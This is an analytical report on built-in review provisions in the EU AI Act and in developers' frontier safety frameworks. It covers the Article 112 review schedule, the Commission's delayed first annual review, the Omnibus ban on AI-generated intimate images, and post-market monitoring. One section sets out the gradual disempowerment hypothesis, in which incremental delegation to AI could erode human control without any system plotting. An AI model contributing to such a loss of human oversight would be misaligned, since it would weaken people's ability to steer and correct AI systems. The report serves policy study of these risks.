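# Built-in review and re-evaluation provisions in AI laws and frontier safety frameworks

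## What a built-in review is and what gradual delegation to AI is

A built-in review is a provision in a law or company policy that requires someone to re-examine that law or policy later. Lawmakers tend to include one when they expect the facts to change faster than the law, and AI is an especially clear case. The European Union's AI Act includes a schedule for its own evaluation. The largest AI developers publish safety policies for their own models, and some of these policies have included timetables for re-testing the models.

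Lawyers call such a provision a review clause. The European Court of Auditors, in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), defined it as a clause that requires the European Commission (the EU's executive) or the member states to carry out "some form of ex-post review" of all or part of a law. The auditors found review clauses in 32 of the 34 laws they examined from 2014 to 2016, but the EU's institutions had no agreed definition of the term. The required reviews varied widely. One law required a full evaluation after three years of application, while another required only an implementation report after ten. To cover company policies as well, a review clause could be defined as a provision that obliges someone to re-examine a law, a list or a framework by a set date or at set intervals.

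A sunset clause fixes a date on which a law expires unless lawmakers formally renew it (Knee Regulatory Research Center, *There Goes the Sun*, 2026). With a review clause, the law stays in force even if everyone forgets about the review. Sunset clauses force a vote, but they often disappoint in practice because lawmakers can renew a law without examining how it has worked. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) gives the example of the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which had 16 sections meant to expire at the end of 2005. Congress reauthorised the Act several times after very little evaluation. The paper concludes that sunset clauses offer protection only when they are well drafted and accompanied by a substantive review.

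A threshold rule starts a duty when some quantity reaches a fixed level rather than on a set date, as a drink-driving limit does. For example, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) belongs in the Act's most demanding class once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Below that level the presumption does not apply, however long the model stays in use and however many people come to rely on it.

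Unlike all of these, continuous monitoring never stops. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for the officials who draft EU laws, describes it as systematic data collection throughout the life of a policy. Monitoring can give early warning of a problem, but it takes an evaluation to establish whether the law caused the change. A review has little evidence to use without monitoring data, which nobody has to read unless a review is required. The European Court of Auditors found monitoring duties for member states in only 73 of 102 laws, and many of the reviews it examined pointed to a need for better data.

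Evaluators also need time. The European Commission advises its staff that an evaluation needs at least three to four years of data, and that a law should not require one more often than every five to eight years. It complains that legislators often set deadlines too short for rigorous work. This advice suits a field like water quality better than AI, where several generations of models can be released and replaced in four years.

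### Five questions to ask of any review

Reviews differ so much that a reader learns very little from the name alone. The answers to five questions describe any review well enough to compare a statutory clause with a promise in a company's policy.

1. What triggers it? The trigger is the condition that starts the review: a date, an amount of compute, or an event such as an incident.
2. What does it examine? This is the unit of assessment, which may be one AI system, one model, one developer, one law, or a whole sector or society.
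3. What evidence does it admit? A reviewer might have a company's own test results, incident reports, official statistics or outside research, and might have to ignore some of them.
4. What does it compare the present with? The baseline is the earlier state that serves for comparison.
5. What must follow from its findings? The answer can be a change in the law, a halt to a product, a published report, or nothing.

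EU reviews are weakest, by design, on the last question. The European Commission tells its officials that the review clauses they propose should not commit it to presenting new legislation, because the treaties leave that choice to the Commission. A review can therefore find a serious fault without obliging anyone to fix it. Parliament and the Council, which pass the laws, add little pressure. The European Court of Auditors found that they seldom respond directly to the Commission's reviews.

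Under the Commission's manual, officials choose indicators that match a law's objectives and give each a baseline and a target. A trend outside those objectives gets no target. At best it counts as "contextual information", a category that includes economic growth, emerging technologies and new patterns of behaviour. If people across Europe were gradually leaving more of their decisions to AI, this would probably appear as background in an evaluation of something else.

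### The AI Act and the companies' frameworks

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and puts strict duties on high-risk systems, which either form part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I) or have a listed use such as recruitment or credit assessment (Annex III). Some other systems have transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI. Most applications, such as spam filters, face few rules or none, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Risk levels*, and general-purpose models have their own rules. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, enforces the Act together with national authorities. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act to delay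 the later stages because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The National Law Review reports that the duties for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Article 112, the Act's review clause, requires checks at intervals of one to four years.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The developer names the capabilities it worries about, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level at which it promises stronger safeguards, and tests whether its models have reached it. A framework is therefore mainly a threshold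 rule, but several developers have added reviews, promising to test again after a set period or a set increase in training compute. The developer writes and applies the framework itself, and can rewrite it.

Under the Act's high-risk duties and the frameworks, assessments mostly cover one system or model at a time. That is reasonable if the danger comes from a particular product, but less obviously so if any danger comes from how many products people use and what they use them for.

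### Gradual delegation and the disempowerment hypothesis

Gradual delegation is a slow rise, across many organisations and systems, in the share of decisions and tasks left to AI. For example, a bank lets a model draft its loan decisions and later lets it approve the small ones. A ministry uses a model to summarise the public's replies to a consultation. A manager stops reading job applications that the software has ranked low. Each step may be sensible, and the term does not imply that the overall rise is bad. The share could in principle be measured, and people can disagree about whether a given level is desirable.

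*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until people could no longer recover it, even if no AI system plotted against them. Unlike most earlier scenarios of AI catastrophe, this one requires neither deliberate misuse nor a sudden seizure of power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that large social systems serve human wants fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott, and choose what to buy. They also influence them without intending to, because the systems cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, so its rulers have a reason to school them, listen to them somewhat, and avoid provoking them too far. Firms need workers and customers. Even a harmful ideology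 lasts only if enough of its believers stay alive and able to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more than elections, at least for states, and they think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Some historical evidence supports their argument. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they link the growth of inclusive institutions to rulers' need for labour, taxes and troops, and they read mass schooling as partly a response to the need for an educated workforce. They also point out that in the United States, consumer spending is steady at around 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Because people do most of the producing and consuming, the economy makes things they want, such as coffee.

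If AI replaces human labour, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. A company that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that doesn't. People stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. Social systems cannot easily correct one another, because those who gain from automation can spend the proceeds on changing policy and public opinion. If this continues far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result.

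In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Growth is strong, and human culture may flourish. The usual statistics look excellent, so a reviewer who relied on them would report that things were going well.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from a mechanism and offer no measurement showing that human influence has already declined. Their argument depends mostly on the step from "institutions need people less" to "institutions serve people less". History supports this step for states that depended on their citizens to varying degrees, but it contains no case of a state that didn't depend on them at all. Critiques of the hypothesis include *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Still, one can take gradual delegation seriously as something to measure without accepting the catastrophic ending.

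*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents, with no single agent causing a defining event. If the hypothesis is correct, regulators would have to focus much of their work on how society adopts AI, which even a perfect pre-release test of one model would not examine.

### Why slow change escapes a threshold

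A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose every employer in a sector hands a tenth of its remaining human decisions to AI each year. After seven years, people would make about 48 per cent of the decisions they used to make (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). A rule that applies when an organisation automates more than a fifth of its decisions within a year would never take effect. A rule based on what a model can do might not apply either, since the models might not have changed. An annual review that compares each year only with the one before would find a fall of a tenth each time. A review would have to compare the current year with the starting point to find that the total had fallen by about half.

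A threshold could catch this, but only if someone set it on the running total for the whole sector and someone collected that total. Whoever writes a threshold rule must choose the quantity in advance, and the convenient quantities apply to a single model or firm.

Researchers who study crises and accidents have long worried that slow change can go unnoticed, even by people whose job is to notice it. They have three terms for this, which are easy to confuse.

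*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to a society's widely shared values or life-sustaining systems. The threat develops over time and from place to place, and smaller events foreshadow it. Political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities deal with it inadequately. Its beginning and end are unclear, whereas an ordinary "fast-burning" crisis starts and finishes quickly. In one of the paper's examples, antibiotic resistance, doctors overprescribe for years, and a superbug then appears in one hospital and later in another. The threat can be visible throughout, but too few people regard it as urgent. Boin and colleagues add that success can make this worse, because attention may fade once officials have treated a symptom. The same could happen with AI if a firm repaired a biased hiring tool and attention faded before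 anyone asked how so many firms came to let software do their hiring.

Drift into failure, a term from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's 2011 book of that name, is the slow movement of an organisation or system towards the edge of safe operation through small decisions that each look reasonable to the people making them. The idea goes back to Rasmussen (1997), whose paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means bankruptcy, the second an unbearable workload, and the third an accident. Managers move the operation away from bankruptcy and workers move it away from overload, so it drifts towards an accident. Backup systems hide this movement, because a breach of one defence has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible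 for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made savings in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect.

Diane Vaughan's 1996 sociological study *The Challenger Launch Decision* is the source of the term "normalisation of deviance", the process by which a group comes to accept a departure from its own earlier standard because the departure keeps happening and nothing terrible follows. The engineers of the space shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to erode the rubber seals. When shuttles came back with eroded seals, the engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and carried that judgement forward to the next flight, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. NASA held a formal readiness review before every launch, but the reviewers had come to measure new damage against damage that earlier flights had survived.

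A creeping crisis gets too little attention, and a fixed review date helps because the review has to start even if nobody is alarmed. Under drift, people may watch their own part of the work closely while the whole changes, so a review needs to cover more than any one organisation. Under normalisation of deviance, the standard itself shifts, so every review will confirm the new normal unless it uses an old baseline that the reviewers are not allowed to change.

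The comparison with AI has limits. All three ideas draw heavily on disasters studied in hindsight, which are poor evidence of how often slow change stops by itself or turns out fine. Engineers can also calculate a ferry's stability limit, but nobody has found an equivalent limit for a society that delegates to AI, or shown that one exists.

A scheduled review has one clear advantage over a threshold, which is that it happens whether or not anything has crossed a line. But what it finds depends on what the reviewers measure. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and a review that looks at one model at a time, against last year's figures, has a narrow measuring channel. This leaves open whether a scheduled review can catch what a threshold misses.

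## Article 112 of the EU AI Act and the first review under it

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to carry out a series of reviews, most of which recur. The first was due in August 2025 and the last is due in 2031. Some cover a single list in the Act, some cover the bodies that enforce it, and one covers the whole Act. The table follows the wording in the Commission's online edition of the article, *Article 112*.

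| Deadline | Subject of the review | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Every year after 1 August 2024 | The list of prohibited practices (Article 5) | A legislative proposal |
| Every year after 1 August 2024 | The list of high-risk uses (Annex III) | A delegated act for uses within the eight existing areas, otherwise a legislative proposal |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | The area headings of Annex III, the transparency duties (Article 50), supervision and governance | A legislative proposal |
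| 2 August 2028, once | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | A legislative proposal |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Further measures, which may be binding |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | Nothing specific to this review |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs an agency to enforce it | A legislative proposal "where appropriate" |
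| 2 August 2031, once | Enforcement of the Act in its first years | A legislative proposal "where appropriate" |

### How a finding can change the Act

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts by itself, under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. It takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. A legislative proposal needs the agreement of both, which usually takes much longer. The Digital Omnibus was proposed on 19 November 2025 and signed on 8 July 2026.

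The signed text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) restates Article 97, which lists the Commission's delegated powers under the Act. Under one of these powers, set out in Article 7, the Commission can add, modify or delete high-risk uses, but it can add them only within the eight areas that Annex III already names: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 97 contains no power to change the prohibitions, the area headings or the transparency duties. If an annual review finds that a prohibition is missing, the Commission can only report this to Parliament and the Council and propose a new law.

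The duration of the annual review also depends on Article 97. The Commission must repeat the review only "until the end of the period of the delegation of power", which runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The delegation then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, and either can revoke it at any time. If one of them ended the delegation, the Commission would no longer have to review the prohibitions every year, even though the delegation gives it no power over them. The Commission must also report on its use of the delegation at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the end of October 2028.

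For all the reviews, the Commission decides whether a finding warrants a proposal. Article 112's general rule requires it to propose amendments "if necessary". The Commission must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, but need not follow them.

The Commission reviews the two lists every year. The rules for general-purpose models deal with the fastest-moving technology in the Act, but their only separate review before the evaluation of the whole Act in 2029 is the one on energy-efficiency standards.

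### What the Digital Omnibus did to the 2028 evaluation

The Omnibus did not change this schedule, and it amends neither Article 112 nor Article 7. It did amend Article 113, which sets the dates on which the high-risk duties begin, delaying them by more than a year for Annex III systems and by a year for Annex I systems. The reviews will therefore take place as originally scheduled, but with much less experience of those duties to examine.

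| Experience with the high-risk duties | Original dates | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems, by August 2028 | 24 months | 8 months |
| Annex I systems, by August 2028 | 12 months | None |
| Annex III systems, by August 2029 | 36 months | 20 months |
| Annex I systems, by August 2029 | 24 months | 12 months |

The Annex I duties begin on 2 August 2028, the day the first four-yearly evaluation is due. Under the original dates, the 2029 evaluation of the whole Act would have just had the three years of data that the Commission recommends as a minimum for Annex III systems, but it will now have less than that for both Annex III and Annex I systems.

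Even eight months of practice is an optimistic estimate for the 2028 evaluation. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The first months of practice will therefore mostly concern new products in the private sector, and evaluators in 2028 will learn little about how a welfare office or a police force copes with the rules. Evaluators also have to stop collecting data before they publish. In the first annual review, the Commission's incident data ended two months before the original deadline, and a similar gap in 2028 would leave six months of practice to evaluate.

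By the 2028 evaluation, authorities will have supervised high-risk systems for only eight months and may not have fined anyone, so the Commission can hardly judge whether supervision works. Article 112 nevertheless requires it to pay specific attention to fines, the staff and money of national authorities, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. The short period matters less for deciding whether Annex III needs a new area, because evidence that a use of AI is dangerous can come from research, courts or the press even before its provider has duties.

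The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. When the Commission evaluates the Office in 2028, it will have about two years of this work to consider. The evaluation will be a self-assessment, because the Office is part of the Commission.

### How the Commission carried out the first annual review

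The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline by more than nine months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* that the Commission had postponed the work because the rules for general-purpose models were more urgent, and that the review would probably describe trends without proposing major changes. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), COM(2026) 234, appeared on 20 May 2026.

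The AI Office had to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for the review, and it chose to draw evidence from the member states, a public consultation, and a database of AI incidents. It also needed a test for when a list should change.

Article 7 sets the test for amending Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose a risk of harm at least as great as that from uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, the system's intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and the harm it has done or could do. The Commission interprets the test to mean that novelty and public concern are not enough without "a demonstrable and comparable risk". To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

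Every proposed addition is therefore compared with the uses already on the list. For example, the incident data included AI cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density. These belong to law enforcement, one of the eight areas. The Commission left them off the list because traffic offences are mostly administrative and have milder consequences than crimes, so the cameras seemed less dangerous than the police uses already there. This comparison keeps the list consistent, but it doesn't take into account how common the cameras are becoming, unless their spread makes their harm comparable to that of the listed uses.

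The Act has no explicit test for the prohibitions, so the Commission inferred one from the law's purpose. A new prohibition may be needed only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, Article 5 does not cover it, and other EU laws also fail to deal with it.

#### Member states and the public

Officials consulted the member states in four meetings of AI Board subgroups in May and June 2025. Most of the governments present saw no need to change the prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. Their usual reason was that they had no experience with the rules yet. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk duties had not begun.

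A few governments raised particular kinds of AI systems. One suggested banning systems for developing or spreading malware, but the Commission thought other laws already covered this. Another wanted Annex III to include systems that decide on driving licences, firearms licences and permits to work with explosives. The Commission found little evidence that these systems should be classed as high-risk, and set them aside for monitoring.

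The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, of which 409 came from organisations. Companies were the largest group, with 150 responses, while 56 came from civil society organisations and 7 from universities. Just over 10 per cent of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and about 20 per cent proposed additions to Annex III. The Commission reported that a "significant number" thought the list of prohibitions sufficient, and a "substantial number" thought the same of Annex III. According to a footnote, it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have had no opinion on the lists, and the results give little indication of how many opposed changes.

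#### The 3,791 incidents

For its third source the Commission used the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. Software compiles this database, chiefly from news reports. Officials took all 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025 and sorted them into six groups:

- Almost half fell outside the Act or under other laws that dealt with them sufficiently. Many were disputes over privacy or copyright, and some involved military AI.
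- About 10 per cent concerned AI in regulated products (Annex I), mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- Some fell under the transparency duties in Article 50, typically deepfakes without a label.
- Some were hypothetical, meaning that nobody had yet come to harm.
- About 20 per cent involved practices that Article 5 might prohibit, or that resembled them.
- About 10 per cent belonged to one of the areas in Annex III.

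Only the last two groups, roughly 1,100 incidents, went on to the second step, in which officials checked whether the current lists already covered each incident and, if not, whether it met the test for an addition. The Commission gave only rough shares because the database's short summaries often lack the details needed to classify a case.

The Commission excluded the incidents under Annex I and Article 50 because it expected those rules to reduce the harm once they applied. It did not yet have evidence of this, and the Omnibus has since postponed the Annex I rules to August 2028.

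The incident study excluded hypothetical incidents to cover only damage that had happened or had been reasonably likely to happen. This keeps speculation out of the law, but it made the study narrower than the legal test it was meant to serve, because Article 7 requires the Commission to consider potential harm and likely use as well as past harm. People could still raise future harms in the consultation, but the Commission tended to answer that there was little empirical evidence for them.

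The database has its own bias because it depends on what journalists choose to cover. They are more likely to report a faked video of a politician than an insurer that quietly overcharges some of its customers. Many of the incidents also happened outside Europe. The Commission acknowledged that the entries were neither complete nor verified.

### What the Commission concluded

The Commission identified one potential gap in the law, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It proposed no amendment and adopted no delegated act. It listed about ten other topics for further monitoring, including emotion recognition in migration, addictive design, financial scams, debt collection and political disinformation. Several of these involved essential services. For example, Annex III covers AI in life and health insurance but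 does not mention motor or home insurance, and respondents complained that it does not clearly cover tenant screening.

Self-help chatbots, which offer emotional support without claiming to be medical devices, show how a product can stay on such a list for years. One member state asked whether they should count as high-risk, and many consultation respondents also raised them. The Commission answered that chatbots marketed as treatments fall under medical device law, that the most manipulative ones may already be illegal, and that those that read users' emotions are high-risk for that reason. Most of the others fit none of the uses in Annex III. The Commission decided to watch them closely "in the coming years".

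Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, called this the most revealing part of the report, noting that such products had already caused documented deaths in Europe. The Commission's limited powers help explain its position. It can add a use to Annex III only inside an existing area, and emotional support does not obviously belong to any of the eight. The annual review did not cover whether the Annex needs a ninth area, because Article 112 leaves that question until August 2028. The Commission could still have proposed legislation at any time, but it chose to wait for evidence.

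The Commission's main explanation for doing so little was that there had not been enough experience yet. It wrote that a fuller evaluation of the prohibitions would be possible only once they had applied "for at least a year" and common problems had begun to emerge. But by publication they had applied for more than fifteen months. The report also describes the Omnibus as still under negotiation, although the negotiators had reached a deal on 7 May. A Portuguese government summary, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), states that the report refers to this deal, but the report's text does not. Officials probably wrote much of the report some months earlier and did not fully update it.

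The explanation is stronger for some questions than for others. No authority could enforce the prohibitions until 2 August 2026, so nobody could tell before then whether they deterred companies. Nor can anybody tell whether the high-risk duties work before they begin. But reviewing the lists is simpler, because it only requires checking whether they leave out harmful uses of AI. The Commission found the gap on intimate images by comparing news reports with the text of Article 5, which required no enforcement experience. It could have examined other topics in the same way.

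### The ban on AI-made intimate images

Article 5 already prohibited AI systems that deceive or manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause significant harm. An app that produces a fake nude photograph harms the person in the picture without deceiving her, exploiting her vulnerabilities or otherwise influencing her behaviour, so the Commission concluded that the existing prohibitions did not apply.

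The Omnibus has since closed the gap, but the order of events suggests that the annual review did not prompt the change.

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 aimed to simplify the Act, and a ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes was never meant to be part of the negotiations. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) traces the change to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature, and within days users were making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone.

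By 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum had asked the Commission to ban AI nudification apps under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported on their letter and noted that the Commission had missed its first annual review of the prohibitions. That month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that the Commission was considering an explicit ban, according to European Newsroom's *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online*.

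France and Spain then proposed adding the ban to Article 5, in a Council document of 11 February described in Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that Parliament's lead negotiators had left the ban out of their first draft, so other political groups considered adding it by amendment. The Commission did not push hard for it. In a written answer to four members of Parliament, summarised in Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Virkkunen argued that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance.

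The Council added the ban to its negotiating position on 10 March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole Omnibus without it. The main groups in Parliament agreed to the ban the next day. The Commission's legal view became public the same week. *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (Irish Times, 2026) quoted a reply to members of Parliament in which the Commission said it had examined whether the Act banned such systems and "concluded that they would not". *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a letter to the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky with the same message.

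Parliament and the Council reached their provisional agreement on 7 May, and the European Commission welcomed it the same day in a press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The report on the annual review followed thirteen days later, so it cannot have caused the ban.

The work behind the report may have had some influence. Its legal analysis reaches the same conclusion as the March replies, and the Commission could well have drawn on one for the other, though no public document confirms this. According to The Next Web, the Commission's admission gave the ban its political momentum. This is doubtful for the Council, because France and Spain had proposed their text a month before the admission. The admission may have helped more in Parliament, where it weakened the argument that existing law was sufficient.

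The preamble to the Omnibus mentions that Article 112 requires the EU to keep the prohibitions under review. It justifies the ban by the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems and doesn't mention the report. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, credited Parliament in the final debate with having fought for the ban.

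The review probably missed its best chance to have an effect because it was delayed. The incident data ended in May 2025 and the consultation closed that July, and both contained complaints about fake nude images. If the Commission had published close to its deadline, it could have pointed out the gap several months before Grok's new feature appeared. It is unclear whether anyone would have acted. The member states had just told the Commission they saw no reason to change the list, and some of the same governments demanded a change only after the scandal.

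#### What the ban covers

Under the Omnibus, the new prohibition applies from 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

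A provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the rule if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification and it has failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This second case matters most for a general image generator like Grok, which is not sold for making such material. A person or organisation that uses a system breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

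The ban thus targets a harm that victims can recognise and attribute to a particular tool. Such harms are the easiest for this kind of review to find because they lead to complaints and news coverage. Even so, politicians acted on this one before the reviewers had published anything.

### The second annual review

The Commission wrote in the first report that its next assessment was "due in 2026" and that it would publish the findings once it had finalised them, but it gave no date. A second report on the anniversary of the Act's entry into force would have had to appear on 1 August 2026, about ten weeks after the first.

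To prepare for the review, the Commission planned to coordinate monitoring with national authorities and the AI Board, especially of the topics it had flagged. It also hoped to learn from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision, but the Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to open theirs.

The second review can draw on somewhat better evidence about the prohibitions, since authorities have been able to enforce most of them since August 2026. But the high-risk duties for Annex III systems only begin in December 2027, so the annual assessments of the list due in 2026 and August 2027 come too early to include any experience with them. Member states that want to leave the list unchanged can give the same reason as in 2025 until the 2028 assessment.

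## Post-market monitoring and incident reporting

The Commission based its first review mostly on opinions and news reports because the AI Act had not yet generated much evidence of its own. Articles 72 and 73 should eventually supply that evidence. Under Article 72, the provider (the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name) must monitor how a high-risk system performs after sale. Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities when the system has caused serious harm. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have similar duties under Article 55.

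### How a provider monitors a system after sale

Post-market monitoring is everything a provider does to collect and review experience with its systems in use, so that it can tell whether something needs immediate correction. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must write a monitoring plan and keep it in the AI system's technical documentation, which the authorities can ask to see. It must also collect, record and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider should be able to tell from this data whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy,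 record-keeping and human oversight.

The monitoring results feed into risk management under Article 9. The provider must identify the system's risks, estimate how serious they are and reduce them to an acceptable level, both before sale and throughout the system's life. This includes evaluating any new risks found in the monitoring data. If the system no longer meets the requirements, Article 20 obliges the provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Monitoring can therefore lead to mandatory action, whereas the Commission can decide to do nothing after a review under Article 112.

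The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, holds much of the useful data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

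Article 72 of the EU AI Act refers to data that deployers "may" provide, but gives providers no explicit right to demand it. A small software company that supplies a large bank will probably get only the data their contract allows. Police forces can withhold their sensitive operational data.

Where relevant, the provider also has to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, applicants might use a chatbot to write CVs in the style that a screening tool scores highly, until the tool's scores no longer separate good candidates from bad ones. The provider could detect this in its own data, but would have more trouble finding out how many of its customers had also automated their interviews and reference checks, unless those systems exchanged data with its own.

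Article 72 of the EU AI Act does not require providers to report their monitoring findings at regular intervals, whereas medicine makers must regularly submit safety reports. Providers keep the data until an authority requests it or a serious incident occurs.

### What the Omnibus changed and when the duties begin

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, including a list of what they must contain, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes the guidance as voluntary. It presents the Omnibus's simplifications as a way to cut costs without materially changing the underlying safety obligations.

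Under the voluntary template, each provider still needs a post-market monitoring plan but can choose its own measures, which makes results harder to compare across companies. If every maker of hiring software had to track the same figures, an authority could compare them and look for a trend across the market. The binding template might not have gone into that much detail either, so it is hard to know how much comparability the switch to a voluntary one removed.

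Providers will also have less time to prepare. The original dates would have given them the template six months before the high-risk duties began. They will now have it three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems, if the Commission meets its deadline.

The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is hard to establish. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and most duties of providers and deployers, including Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and follow the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, accordingly lists both as in force since that day, even for AI in many of the regulated products under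 Annex I.

This is formally correct but probably has no practical effect yet. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet. The duties should therefore begin in practice on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A court could disagree, but it would have to explain how a system can be high-risk before Article 6 applies. The exemption for systems already on the market will still apply.

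### Which harms a provider has to report

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

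The European Commission was required to issue guidance for providers on incident reporting by August 2025, and it published a draft for consultation that September. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summary by the privacy think tank FPF, the final version had still not been published as of summer 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system malfunctions when it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation, such as when its accuracy drops significantly. The harm can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result. A system can also cause a serious incident while working as designed. In one of the draft's examples, software that decides where to cut electricity uses a stand-in for household income, so poor districts systematically lose power.

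The draft narrows the third kind of harm. The Act does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, but the Commission would make a breach reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights "on a large scale". The Commission wants to spare authorities many reports that need no action. This is reasonable, but the draft also lists early detection of harmful patterns as the first aim of incident reporting, and such patterns usually begin with small cases.

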